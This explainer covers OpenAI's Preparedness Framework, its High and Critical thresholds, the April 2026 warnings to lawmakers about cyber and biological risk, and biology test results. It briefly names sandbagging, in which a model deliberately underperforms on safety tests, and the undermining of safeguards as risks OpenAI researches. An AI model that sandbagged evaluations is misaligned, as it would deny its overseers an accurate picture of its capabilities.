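# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework thresholds and its April 2026 warnings about bioweapons and cyberattacks

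## What is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and what happens when a model reaches a threshold?

In April 2026, OpenAI briefed congressional committees and the White House on its new AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly named cyberattacks and biological misuse as the most pressing dangers of upcoming models.

OpenAI measures both dangers with its Preparedness Framework, a published policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need specified safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower a model's risk, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting who gets access. The policy has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches Critical, the upper level, needs them during development. OpenAI's own staff apply the policy, and its leadership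 decides on releases and amendments, subject to the board.

### From four levels to two

OpenAI published the first version of the framework, a beta, in December 2023. It rated each kind of risk on a four-level scale from low to critical, once for the bare model and once with the model's protections ("mitigations") switched on. OpenAI allowed itself to deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation, and to keep developing only those that scored high or below.

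Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released in April 2025, removed the low and medium levels because, according to the change log, they "were not operationally involved" in the work. It also removed the score after mitigation. OpenAI had come to see rerunning the capability tests on a safeguarded model as a flawed approach, and decided to assess each safeguard separately instead. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the two remaining levels as thresholds tied to specific commitments.

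It's not obvious whether this made the policy stricter or looser. The beta barred the release of any model that still scored high with its protections on. Under version 2, no score bars release by itself, and the decision depends on whether OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough. A model with excellent safeguards might have been released under either version.

The list of risks also got shorter. The beta covered persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and "model autonomy" alongside biological, chemical and cyber risks. Version 2 sets capability levels for three kinds of severe risk, called tracked categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

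OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework drew criticism. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) put the change in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria and that many of its problems need a response from society at large. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that reasoning for medium-level persuasion but rejects it for anything stronger. It argues that no response by society could cope with persuasion at the old critical level, and that a company needs to track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

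### Which text applied in April 2026

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, giving its test results, framework ratings and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, defines Critical cyber capability in the same words as Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025.

On 28 May, OpenAI published a second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document's risk tiers include "harmful manipulation", so a risk closely related to the one in the persuasion dispute has returned in a document written with legal requirements in mind.

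The first sign of a real revision came in August 2026, when OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would "evolve" the text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way. On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the definition from version 2, and on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. No version 3 seems to have appeared by early December.

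### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI reserves the framework for "severe harm", by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Plenty of serious misuse falls below that bar, and OpenAI handles it by other means. To become a tracked category, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. The risk is plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to the severe harm.
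2. It is measurable, in that tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. It is severe. A believable threat model (an account of who does what, and how) ends in harm of the size just defined.
4. It is "net new": nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using tools from about 2021, without frontier AI.
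5. It is "instantaneous or irremediable", so that people feel the harm at once or no feasible measure can remedy it.

The criteria can exclude even severe risks, such as nuclear weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to build one is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Fissile material is also hard to get. The company therefore placed nuclear and radiological capabilities among its "research categories", for which it develops threat models and tests but sets no High or Critical level.

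Four other abilities share that status: acting over long periods without direction, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", which means performing differently on a safety test than in real use. Some of them still matter to the tracked categories. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on a biology test, its score can't be used to judge how dangerous it is. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a test method that overcomes the problem, or else by assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

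### What the two levels require

A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. It reaches the Critical threshold if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". The specific definitions and some of the requirements at the High level differ between biology and cybersecurity.

| | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
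|---|---|---|---|
| High: security controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High: safeguards against misuse | Before external release | For external release | None listed |
| High: safeguards against a misaligned model | None listed | For large-scale internal use | None listed |
| Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and controls | Same | Same |

Reaching the High threshold restricts a model's release, and reaching Critical restricts its development. High also imposes security requirements during development and, in cybersecurity, restricts large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also raises concerns about where OpenAI set the cyber thresholds.

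The same critique points out a bigger gap in the Critical rule. OpenAI must stop development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection, and in April 2025 it had not specified one. The company wrote then that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any. Instead, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gave the company's first Critical rating, in cybersecurity, while the definition from version 2 was still in use.

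### From test results to a decision

The procedure covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agentic system (one that carries out long tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. It also covers updates with an unexpected jump in ability. OpenAI may also review an old model again if it changes the terms of release, for instance by letting customers fine-tune the model or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

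OpenAI first runs tests to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. Testers use its strongest settings, the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task) and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations". Before each evaluation, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached a capability level. In one biology test, GPT-5.5 had to find errors in laboratory procedures, and the indicative threshold was 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. If automated results are not enough, OpenAI can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, assessments by outside organizations or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

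Staff compile the automated test results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. They send the report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The group makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, so a score above the indicative threshold doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

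If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI considers whether the protections are adequate. In a second document, the Safeguards Report, staff list the ways severe harm could occur under the planned release and match each to specific safeguards. They also give evidence that those safeguards work, estimate the remaining risk, and note the limits of the analysis. OpenAI assesses harm from a malicious person using the model separately from harm caused by a misaligned model itself.

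The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the model's capability, the threat model, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, request more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different terms of release. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI sets a target for how well each safeguard should work, but version 2 has no figure for how much overall risk is acceptable, so the group's recommendation depends heavily on its judgment.

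The group only advises. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. It can make these decisions without the group's participation, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. Amendments to the framework go through the same process.

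The board oversees OpenAI's leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Only the board can overrule the chief executive in this procedure. But version 2 does not require the committee or the board to review any particular release before it happens.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the policy does not guarantee any mitigation practices. OpenAI does use the procedure, and in 2026 it delayed parts of a model's development because of it. But under the framework's rules on who decides, a chief executive who disagreed with the Safety Advisory Group could still release a model unless the board stepped in.

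It was also somewhat unclear in 2026 who did the underlying work. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) drew on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's responsibilities among existing teams. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for the three tracked categories all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Either way, the formal roles of the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board are the same.

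### "Treated as High"

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the model as High in both biology and cybersecurity, meaning that the model gets High safeguards as a precaution, though tests have not shown for certain that it reaches that level.

A model that fails a capability test might have succeeded with a better prompt, a longer run or a better scaffold. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do in the real world. Under the framework, it also starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

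GPT-5.5's mixed results on two biology tests could support either a High rating or a lower one. The model beat the median expert's 22.1% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, but fell short of the experts' 54% on a test about faults in published laboratory protocols. Wrongly treating such a model as High would subject legitimate researchers to needless refusals and checks, while wrongly treating it as below High could lead to the severe harm that the framework exists to prevent.

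OpenAI later applied the same logic to the next level up, Critical. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. It paused some internal work on Astra more than three weeks before it settled on the rating.

The precautionary label is less informative, though, because "treated as High" could describe a model just short of the threshold or one well past it. There is also no level between High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 all got the same cybersecurity label, even though OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more capable than GPT-5.4 and strengthened its safeguards to match.

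### A rating is not a measure of remaining risk

OpenAI rates a model's capability based on what it can do with its refusals largely removed. In the Safeguards Report, staff separately assess how much danger remains once the safeguards are on. That danger can differ between versions of the same model, such as a filtered version for the general public and a less restricted one for vetted security professionals. Because the two assessments are separate, OpenAI could rate Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judge its safeguards sufficient for release. Under the beta's rules, a model that still scored critical after mitigation could not have stayed in development.

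Outsiders can check a model's capabilities more easily than its safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for major releases and, for models beyond the High threshold, information about the safeguards. But it may summarize or redact this material to protect safety or intellectual property, and the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing the Safeguards Report itself.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

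Under Version 2, OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable protections. The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm but still inconvenience legitimate users just as much.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that such a release has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

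The main objection is that such a clause invites a race to the bottom. If several companies adopted it, one careless release could give all the others grounds to relax, and each would only need to stay somewhat better than the worst. OpenAI acknowledges this danger in the text and offers the last condition as the remedy. That condition requires OpenAI to remain more careful than its rival, but a standard set relative to the least careful developer may be very low. OpenAI also decides whether the conditions hold. The most useful condition is probably the duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, since outsiders can at least see whether OpenAI has met it.

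Under this clause, a rival's release can affect the safeguards OpenAI requires. But it shouldn't affect whether a risk counts as "net new", even if many dangerous models already exist, because OpenAI makes that comparison against the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.

Competitors' conduct also enters through the regular review. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, and OpenAI does not require itself to tell the public when it does so. A rival's weak safeguards could thus make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI did not invoke it in its August and September 2026 announcements about Astra.

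## What did OpenAI tell lawmakers and the public in April 2026?

On 6 April, Altman publicly warned about cyberattacks and new pathogens. About two weeks later, OpenAI reportedly briefed Congress and the White House behind closed doors. The public knows about those briefings only from a committee aide and a brief comment by OpenAI. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI warned Congress about cyberattacks in April, but not that it also warned Congress about bioweapons.

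| Date in April 2026 | Event | What the public has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI's policy paper, Altman's Axios interview, OpenAI's online event | The paper and transcripts |
| 21 | Demonstration of GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal cyber staff | A press report, with remarks by two named OpenAI officials |
| 22 | Demonstration of "jailbroken" AI to House members, run by government-backed researchers | Lawmakers' comments and a committee summary |
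| 23 | Classified briefing for House Homeland Security staff | An aide's description of the topics |
| 23 | Release of GPT-5.5 | The system card |
| Week of 20 | Briefings for other House and Senate committees and the White House | OpenAI's statement that it held them |

### The Axios interview

On 6 April, OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. The company called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Altman discussed them in *OpenAI's warning*, a 22-minute Axios video interview with the news site's co-founder Mike Allen.

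Altman said OpenAI was preparing to launch its next generation of models, which would be "a very significant step forward". He said scientists were making small discoveries with the current models, and some might make the most important discovery of their decade with the next ones. He added that a programmer who was now two or three times as productive might soon do the work of a whole team. He didn't name a model, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seventeen days later.

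He then turned to "the scary side". The main areas OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework, he said, are cybersecurity and biology. He seemed about to add something, and then told Allen he would "stop at those two". That left out AI self-improvement, the third tracked category in OpenAI's framework. (It came up that afternoon anyway, when an OpenAI panel gave March 2028 as the company's official goal for an automated AI researcher.)

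On cybersecurity, Altman expected "significant threats we have to mitigate" within a year. In the most quoted part of the interview, Allen said that AI companies had been telling him and a colleague that a "world-shaking" cyberattack could well happen that year, and suggested that Altman seemed to agree. Altman answered, "I think that's totally possible," but gave no probability. He added that avoiding such an attack would take a tremendous amount of work, with security companies, the big platforms and governments all using AI to secure their systems quickly.

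His biology warning was more conditional than the headlines suggested. He said models would clearly become very good at advanced biology, which would help cure diseases, and that someone would try to misuse them. He thought that as long as the best models belonged to "pretty responsible companies", those companies could limit the danger by training their models well and using classifiers, automatic systems that flag or block dangerous requests. He was worried about the approach of very capable open-source models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's protections. He said terrorist groups using "these models" to try to create novel pathogens was "no longer a theoretical thing", or would soon stop being one.

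The Axios (2026) column on the interview condensed this heavily. Allen and his co-author Jim VandeHei wrote that Altman had called cyberattacks and biological attacks the two most immediate threats. The closest match in the interview is Altman's reply when Allen asked which gap had to close that year. He picked cybersecurity and called biosecurity "another really important one". The column also quoted his remark about pathogens but left out his point about open-source models. Someone who read only the column could easily conclude that Altman was describing what OpenAI's own next models would let terrorists do, but in the interview he was mostly describing what could happen once anyone could obtain models that good.

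### What the policy paper proposed

Most of the paper concerns the economy, with proposals such as a public wealth fund and a shorter working week. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026) reproduced the central passage on risks, in which OpenAI wrote that "some systems may be misused for cyber or biological harm" and that others may act beyond meaningful human oversight. The passage is much milder than Altman's statement that day and gives no date.

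OpenAI's newsletter summary, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists nine proposals under the heading of building a resilient society. Four of them bear directly on dangerous models:

- tools, and markets for tools, that detect and prevent misuse in fields such as cyber and biology
- audits before and after release, for a narrow set of future models that pose national security risks
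- "containment playbooks", or coordinated plans for limiting the harm from a dangerous or uncontrolled system
- a system through which companies report failures, misuse and near misses to the authorities

The containment proposal covers AI systems that are hard to recall because they act autonomously and can copy themselves. OpenAI's summary of the ideas doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework or its High and Critical levels. A reader in Congress could learn from it that OpenAI favored audits for some dangerous models, but not which level OpenAI had assigned to its own models.

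Altman explained the reasoning behind these proposals at the online event that afternoon, which OpenAI published as *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). The speaker labels in that transcript are unreliable, but Lagonsin's *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate* (2026) attributes the remarks on cybersecurity and biology to Altman.

Altman said that "classical AI safety thinking" assumed the world would contain very few AIs and that it would be enough to make those few behave. He now expected many AIs, some of them open-source, and argued that careful developers could not protect everyone by restricting their own models. In cybersecurity, the ability to write code is also the ability to find flaws in it, so a developer can't easily remove one and keep the other. Altman proposed giving trusted defenders the strongest models first so that they could repair software before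 attackers obtained something similar. He admitted that this would not fix all software, because some power plant would be running a program that no one had understood for 20 years and no one could patch.

Altman expected "a bio version of this". Developers had planned to stop their models from helping to create pathogens, but he predicted that "someone at some point is gonna use some model to develop a pathogen", so the world would need detection systems and rapid treatments. This was his firmest statement on biology that day, since in the Axios interview he had said only that someone would *try* to misuse the models. He gave no date and did not say the model would be OpenAI's. He also said that OpenAI still had a duty to build safe systems.

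### The demonstration and the briefings

OpenAI officials addressed a much narrower subject in Washington later in the month. On Tuesday 21 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, the company demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 cyber defense practitioners from across the federal government, most of whom ran day-to-day defense. OpenAI had released the model, a more permissive version of GPT-5.4 for security work, to vetted users the week before.

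OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told attendees that the company's approach to access would let organizations such as local water utilities use advanced AI tools. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said OpenAI hoped to work with departments on their most important uses and set up channels for sharing threat information. OpenAI was also working with state governments, and that week it began briefing the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) so that they could apply for access. The event served as both a warning and a product launch for an audience of potential users.

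Two days later, OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* is the main public source. A committee aide told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had given separate classified briefings. The aide described them as "proactive engagement" on recent frontier models, including their implications for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The briefings also touched on a White House memo that accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

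The committee was already interested in Chinese AI. In April, its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and the chairman of the House's China committee opened a joint investigation into the risks of adopting Chinese models (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). Copying a model could plausibly make misuse easier, since the copy may not have the original's safeguards, but no report indicates whether OpenAI made that argument to the staff.

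OpenAI told Axios that this was one of several briefings it held for House and Senate committees that week and that it had also briefed the White House. It did not name the other committees or give the topics. The report doesn't identify who spoke for the company. Altman's own reported plan to brief the administration and lawmakers came later and appears in Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (22 July 2026).

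Anthropic's actions probably explain much of the focus on cybersecurity. It had decided not to release its Mythos Preview model publicly because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. It had instead offered the model to only about 40 companies and organizations, at least two of them in the federal government. OpenAI chose to release one model widely with strong safeguards and a more permissive one to vetted defenders. Agencies were therefore deciding how to get access to two new hacking tools in the same weeks that committee staff were asking what the tools could do.

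### The "jailbroken" AI demonstration

Lawmakers' most alarmed comments that week were about a different event, a closed-door demonstration of AI models without their safety guardrails, which the committee hosted on Wednesday 22 April. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) credits the presentations to a Department of Homeland Security center that leads research on how terrorists adapt new technology. The center had found that extremists were increasingly turning to "uncensored" models.

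All House members could attend the demonstration and try the models themselves. Representative Gabe Evans told Politico that models without safeguards had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb (Nickel, *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*). Other members saw how such tools could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and Representative Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind".

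These remarks were about the demonstration, not anything OpenAI said. The demonstration showed members of Congress tools that, in Ogles' words, were mostly "readily off the shelf", while OpenAI's classified session the next day was for staff and covered its newest models. The demonstration lends some support to Altman's general point that a company's safeguards can't protect the public from models that lack them. But getting an answer about a nuclear bomb is far from being able to build one, and the public accounts don't show how accurate or useful the answers were.

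### Did OpenAI warn lawmakers about biology, or name a threshold?

No public report or document seems to record OpenAI warning lawmakers about biology in April 2026. The aide's account of the House briefing covers cybersecurity and Chinese copying, and the accounts of the demonstration to federal staff cover only cyber defense.

This is only weak evidence that the subject never came up, because the aide gave a short description of a classified meeting and OpenAI disclosed no topics for its other briefings. OpenAI was also working on biology at the time. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in June, notes that the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April. Lawmakers could also watch the Axios interview, which Allen opened by promising to cover what "DC" needed to do to get ready, so Altman's warning about pathogens in it was at least loosely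 addressed to Washington. His next public warning on biology addressed to Congress itself appears to be a June open letter about screening orders for synthetic DNA, which he signed with other AI executives (Quartz, 2026).

Nobody is on record as naming a framework level to lawmakers in April. Altman mentioned the Preparedness Framework to Axios but not its High or Critical levels, and the aide's account mentions neither the framework nor a level. OpenAI had already forecast publicly in 2025 that coming models would reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the biology forecast in June, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the cybersecurity forecast in December.

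OpenAI was already applying the High label by April 2026. On the day of the House briefing, it published the GPT-5.5 system card, which stated that it was treating the model as High in both categories. Committee staff could have looked up the newest model's rating that afternoon. As long as the briefings stay classified, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's briefers explained that rating or said how far they thought the next models were from Critical.

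### Warning or marketing?

Many people read the April statements as self-promotion. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats the policy paper as an advertisement in which OpenAI presents itself as the responsible guide to a technology it also describes as almost unimaginably powerful. Salvaggio places the policy paper in the context of growing competition, a coming share sale and the difficulty of living up to OpenAI's own hype. Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw the paper's ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". It also noted that The New Yorker had that same day published an investigation that raised questions about Altman's trustworthiness, including on AI safety.

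Allen and VandeHei accepted part of this in their column. They wrote that Altman "has every reason to hype the technology" in order to raise money at higher valuations, and described the paper as an attempt to shape regulation early. But they replied that OpenAI's models are among the best-performing and fastest-selling in the world. (Axios disclosed in the column that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI.) Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argued that suspicion of self-interest is warranted, but that the proposals deserve serious attention because governments had produced nothing as comprehensive.

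Neither reply answers the objection as it applies to the warnings. Strong sales suggest that Altman is in a position to know what is coming, but they don't show that he described it accurately, and a policy proposal can be worth discussing even if the forecast behind it is exaggerated. The suspicion also has some basis in what Altman said at OpenAI's event. He argued that OpenAI's safeguards give the world more time only "as long as we stay at the frontier", which is exactly what OpenAI's investors would want. He may well be right, because restrictions on the best models achieve little once unrestricted models are just as good.

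Still, a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and frightening the public can hurt the company. In early April, attackers targeted Altman's San Francisco home twice in one week, and according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) he wrote afterwards that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back from the public is better evidence that the cyber concern was sincere, because doing so normally means giving up sales, although the scarcity could also serve as advertising. Nothing comparable happened publicly for biology that month, so the case for taking Altman's warning about it seriously depends much more on OpenAI's own test results.

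## What does the biological threshold mean, and which models had reached it?

When Altman warned about pathogens in April 2026, OpenAI had been applying the biology safeguards required at its High threshold to its strongest models for nine months. It applied them as a precaution, without proof that any of the models could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. No OpenAI model appears to have reached the Critical threshold in biology by early December 2026.

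### How OpenAI defines the two levels in biology

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI sets the High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's example is something comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A, which includes smallpox and anthrax.
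- Once someone connects it to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention".

OpenAI associates its High threshold with more frequent terror attacks using known agents, and its Critical threshold with a threat that could kill millions and that society has few ways to stop.

A novice, in this definition, is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which could describe a biology undergraduate but excludes most of the public. Press reports used broader terms. Axios described the concern as help for people without a background in biology, and *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding* (Nolan, 2025) extended it to people with "no scientific background". A model that could guide complete laypeople to a working weapon would be well past the High threshold.

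"Counterfactual" help is help beyond what the novice could get anyway. The baseline is again the tools of 2021, so the imaginary novice has search engines, textbooks and published papers, but no modern chatbot. Because this baseline is fixed, a new model can be High even if it adds nothing to what last year's models offered. Comparing a model with its predecessor, as OpenAI and outside testers often do, therefore doesn't directly show whether the model is High.

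OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningful". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The definition also gives no time limit or budget, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a model is High based on the same evidence.

There is also a gap between the levels. Read literally, neither High nor Critical covers helping an expert make a known pathogen more quickly, because the expert is not a novice and the pathogen is not new. This matters because much of the outside testing has been about experts.

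A model can meet the condition about automated laboratories with a regulated threat, meaning a known one that the law already controls, as long as the model does all the work. How close a model comes to meeting the condition therefore depends partly on the machines available to it. One reason for concern about this, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is that an attacker could test many more candidate threats.

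OpenAI gives chemical weapons little separate attention. It considers biological threats potentially more severe and uses its biology tests as indicators for the whole category. A High rating in "biological and chemical" is therefore weak evidence about chemical weapons.

### The June 2025 forecast

OpenAI predicted in June 2025 that its models would soon reach High. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected "some of the successors" of o3, its reasoning model at the time, to do so, but he gave no date.

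Heidecke said that AI could not yet create completely unknown biological threats, and that OpenAI was more worried about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". The framework makes the same distinction between its High and Critical levels. Some readers may have missed this because Nolan described the level OpenAI expected to reach as its "highest risk tier", although Critical is higher.

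### The ratings in order

The forecast came true within about a month, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and treated it as High in biology. ChatGPT agent browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that it was the first model OpenAI had treated this way.

| Date | Model | Biological and chemical rating |
|---|---|---|
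| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High; the first |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Treated as High |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Treated as High, like GPT-5.4 Thinking before it |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Treated as High; the first Instant model |
| 3 June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | High, below Critical |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High; the first smaller models |
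| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Treated as High, not Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High |

OpenAI wrote in ChatGPT agent's system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used nearly the same sentence about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

The High label now covers models of quite different ability. Instant models answer with little reasoning. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant fell short of the expert baseline on two of the four tests OpenAI uses for the High level, and passed another only if its refusals counted as correct. OpenAI treated it as High anyway, so a model evidently doesn't need to pass most of the tests.

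OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 further on life-science data and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. Only approved organizations can use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory help, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. It also matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk-related biology test except one about virology, but it remained below Critical. OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology or on creating biological threats, so this result doesn't show how capable a model could become with such training.

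In July, OpenAI gave the High label to all three sizes of GPT-5.6, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. It did the same for updated versions of Sol and Luna in August. A year earlier, such capabilities had justified special precautions for one flagship product.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the latest two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both rated High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

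### How OpenAI tests for High

OpenAI's tests for this level follow from a guess about what stops novices. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI hypothesizes that a main bottleneck is learning wet-lab skills (hands-on laboratory work), especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people usually pick up by doing the work. Four tests check whether a model can match experts at this:

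- Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology uses 350 questions about virology experiments, some with images, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. OpenAI's threshold is roughly the 80th-percentile score among 36 experts.
- ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 short-answer questions about errors in commonly published laboratory procedures. OpenAI gave the same test to 19 scientists with doctorates.
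- Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat. The baseline is the score for the experts' most common answer to each question.
- TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about 52 procedures that scientists wrote from their own laboratory work, so a model can't find the answers online.

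The GPT-5.5 card also lists three tests that don't concern novices' practical problems. One compared the model's general knowledge of biochemistry with that of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had decided in advance that a 30% jump would warrant further investigation, but the score rose from 30.97% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 32.32% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses much more computing power per answer, scored 39.26%.

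The other two tests were about design. In one, the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target from a set of very similar candidates. In the other, it designed DNA sequences in competition with Ledidi, a free specialized program. In July, OpenAI listed three tests for Critical: these two and a new one on predicting the behavior of a kind of viral shell used in gene therapy (AAV). It dropped the biochemistry comparison from the list.

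The table shows how three flagship models did. For Astra, the figures in brackets count refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: virology troubleshooting | 31% | Above the expert average of 22.1% | 55.5% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| High: ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | 43.5% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| High: tacit knowledge | 80% | Above 84.1%, counting refusals | 84.1% at most, counting refusals | 63.3% (90.0%) |
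| High: TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Above 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Critical: AAV prediction | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Critical: protein binding | 50%, then 30% from July | "Minimal capability" | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Critical: DNA design | 80%, then 90% from July | Far below | 13.7% | 11.3% |

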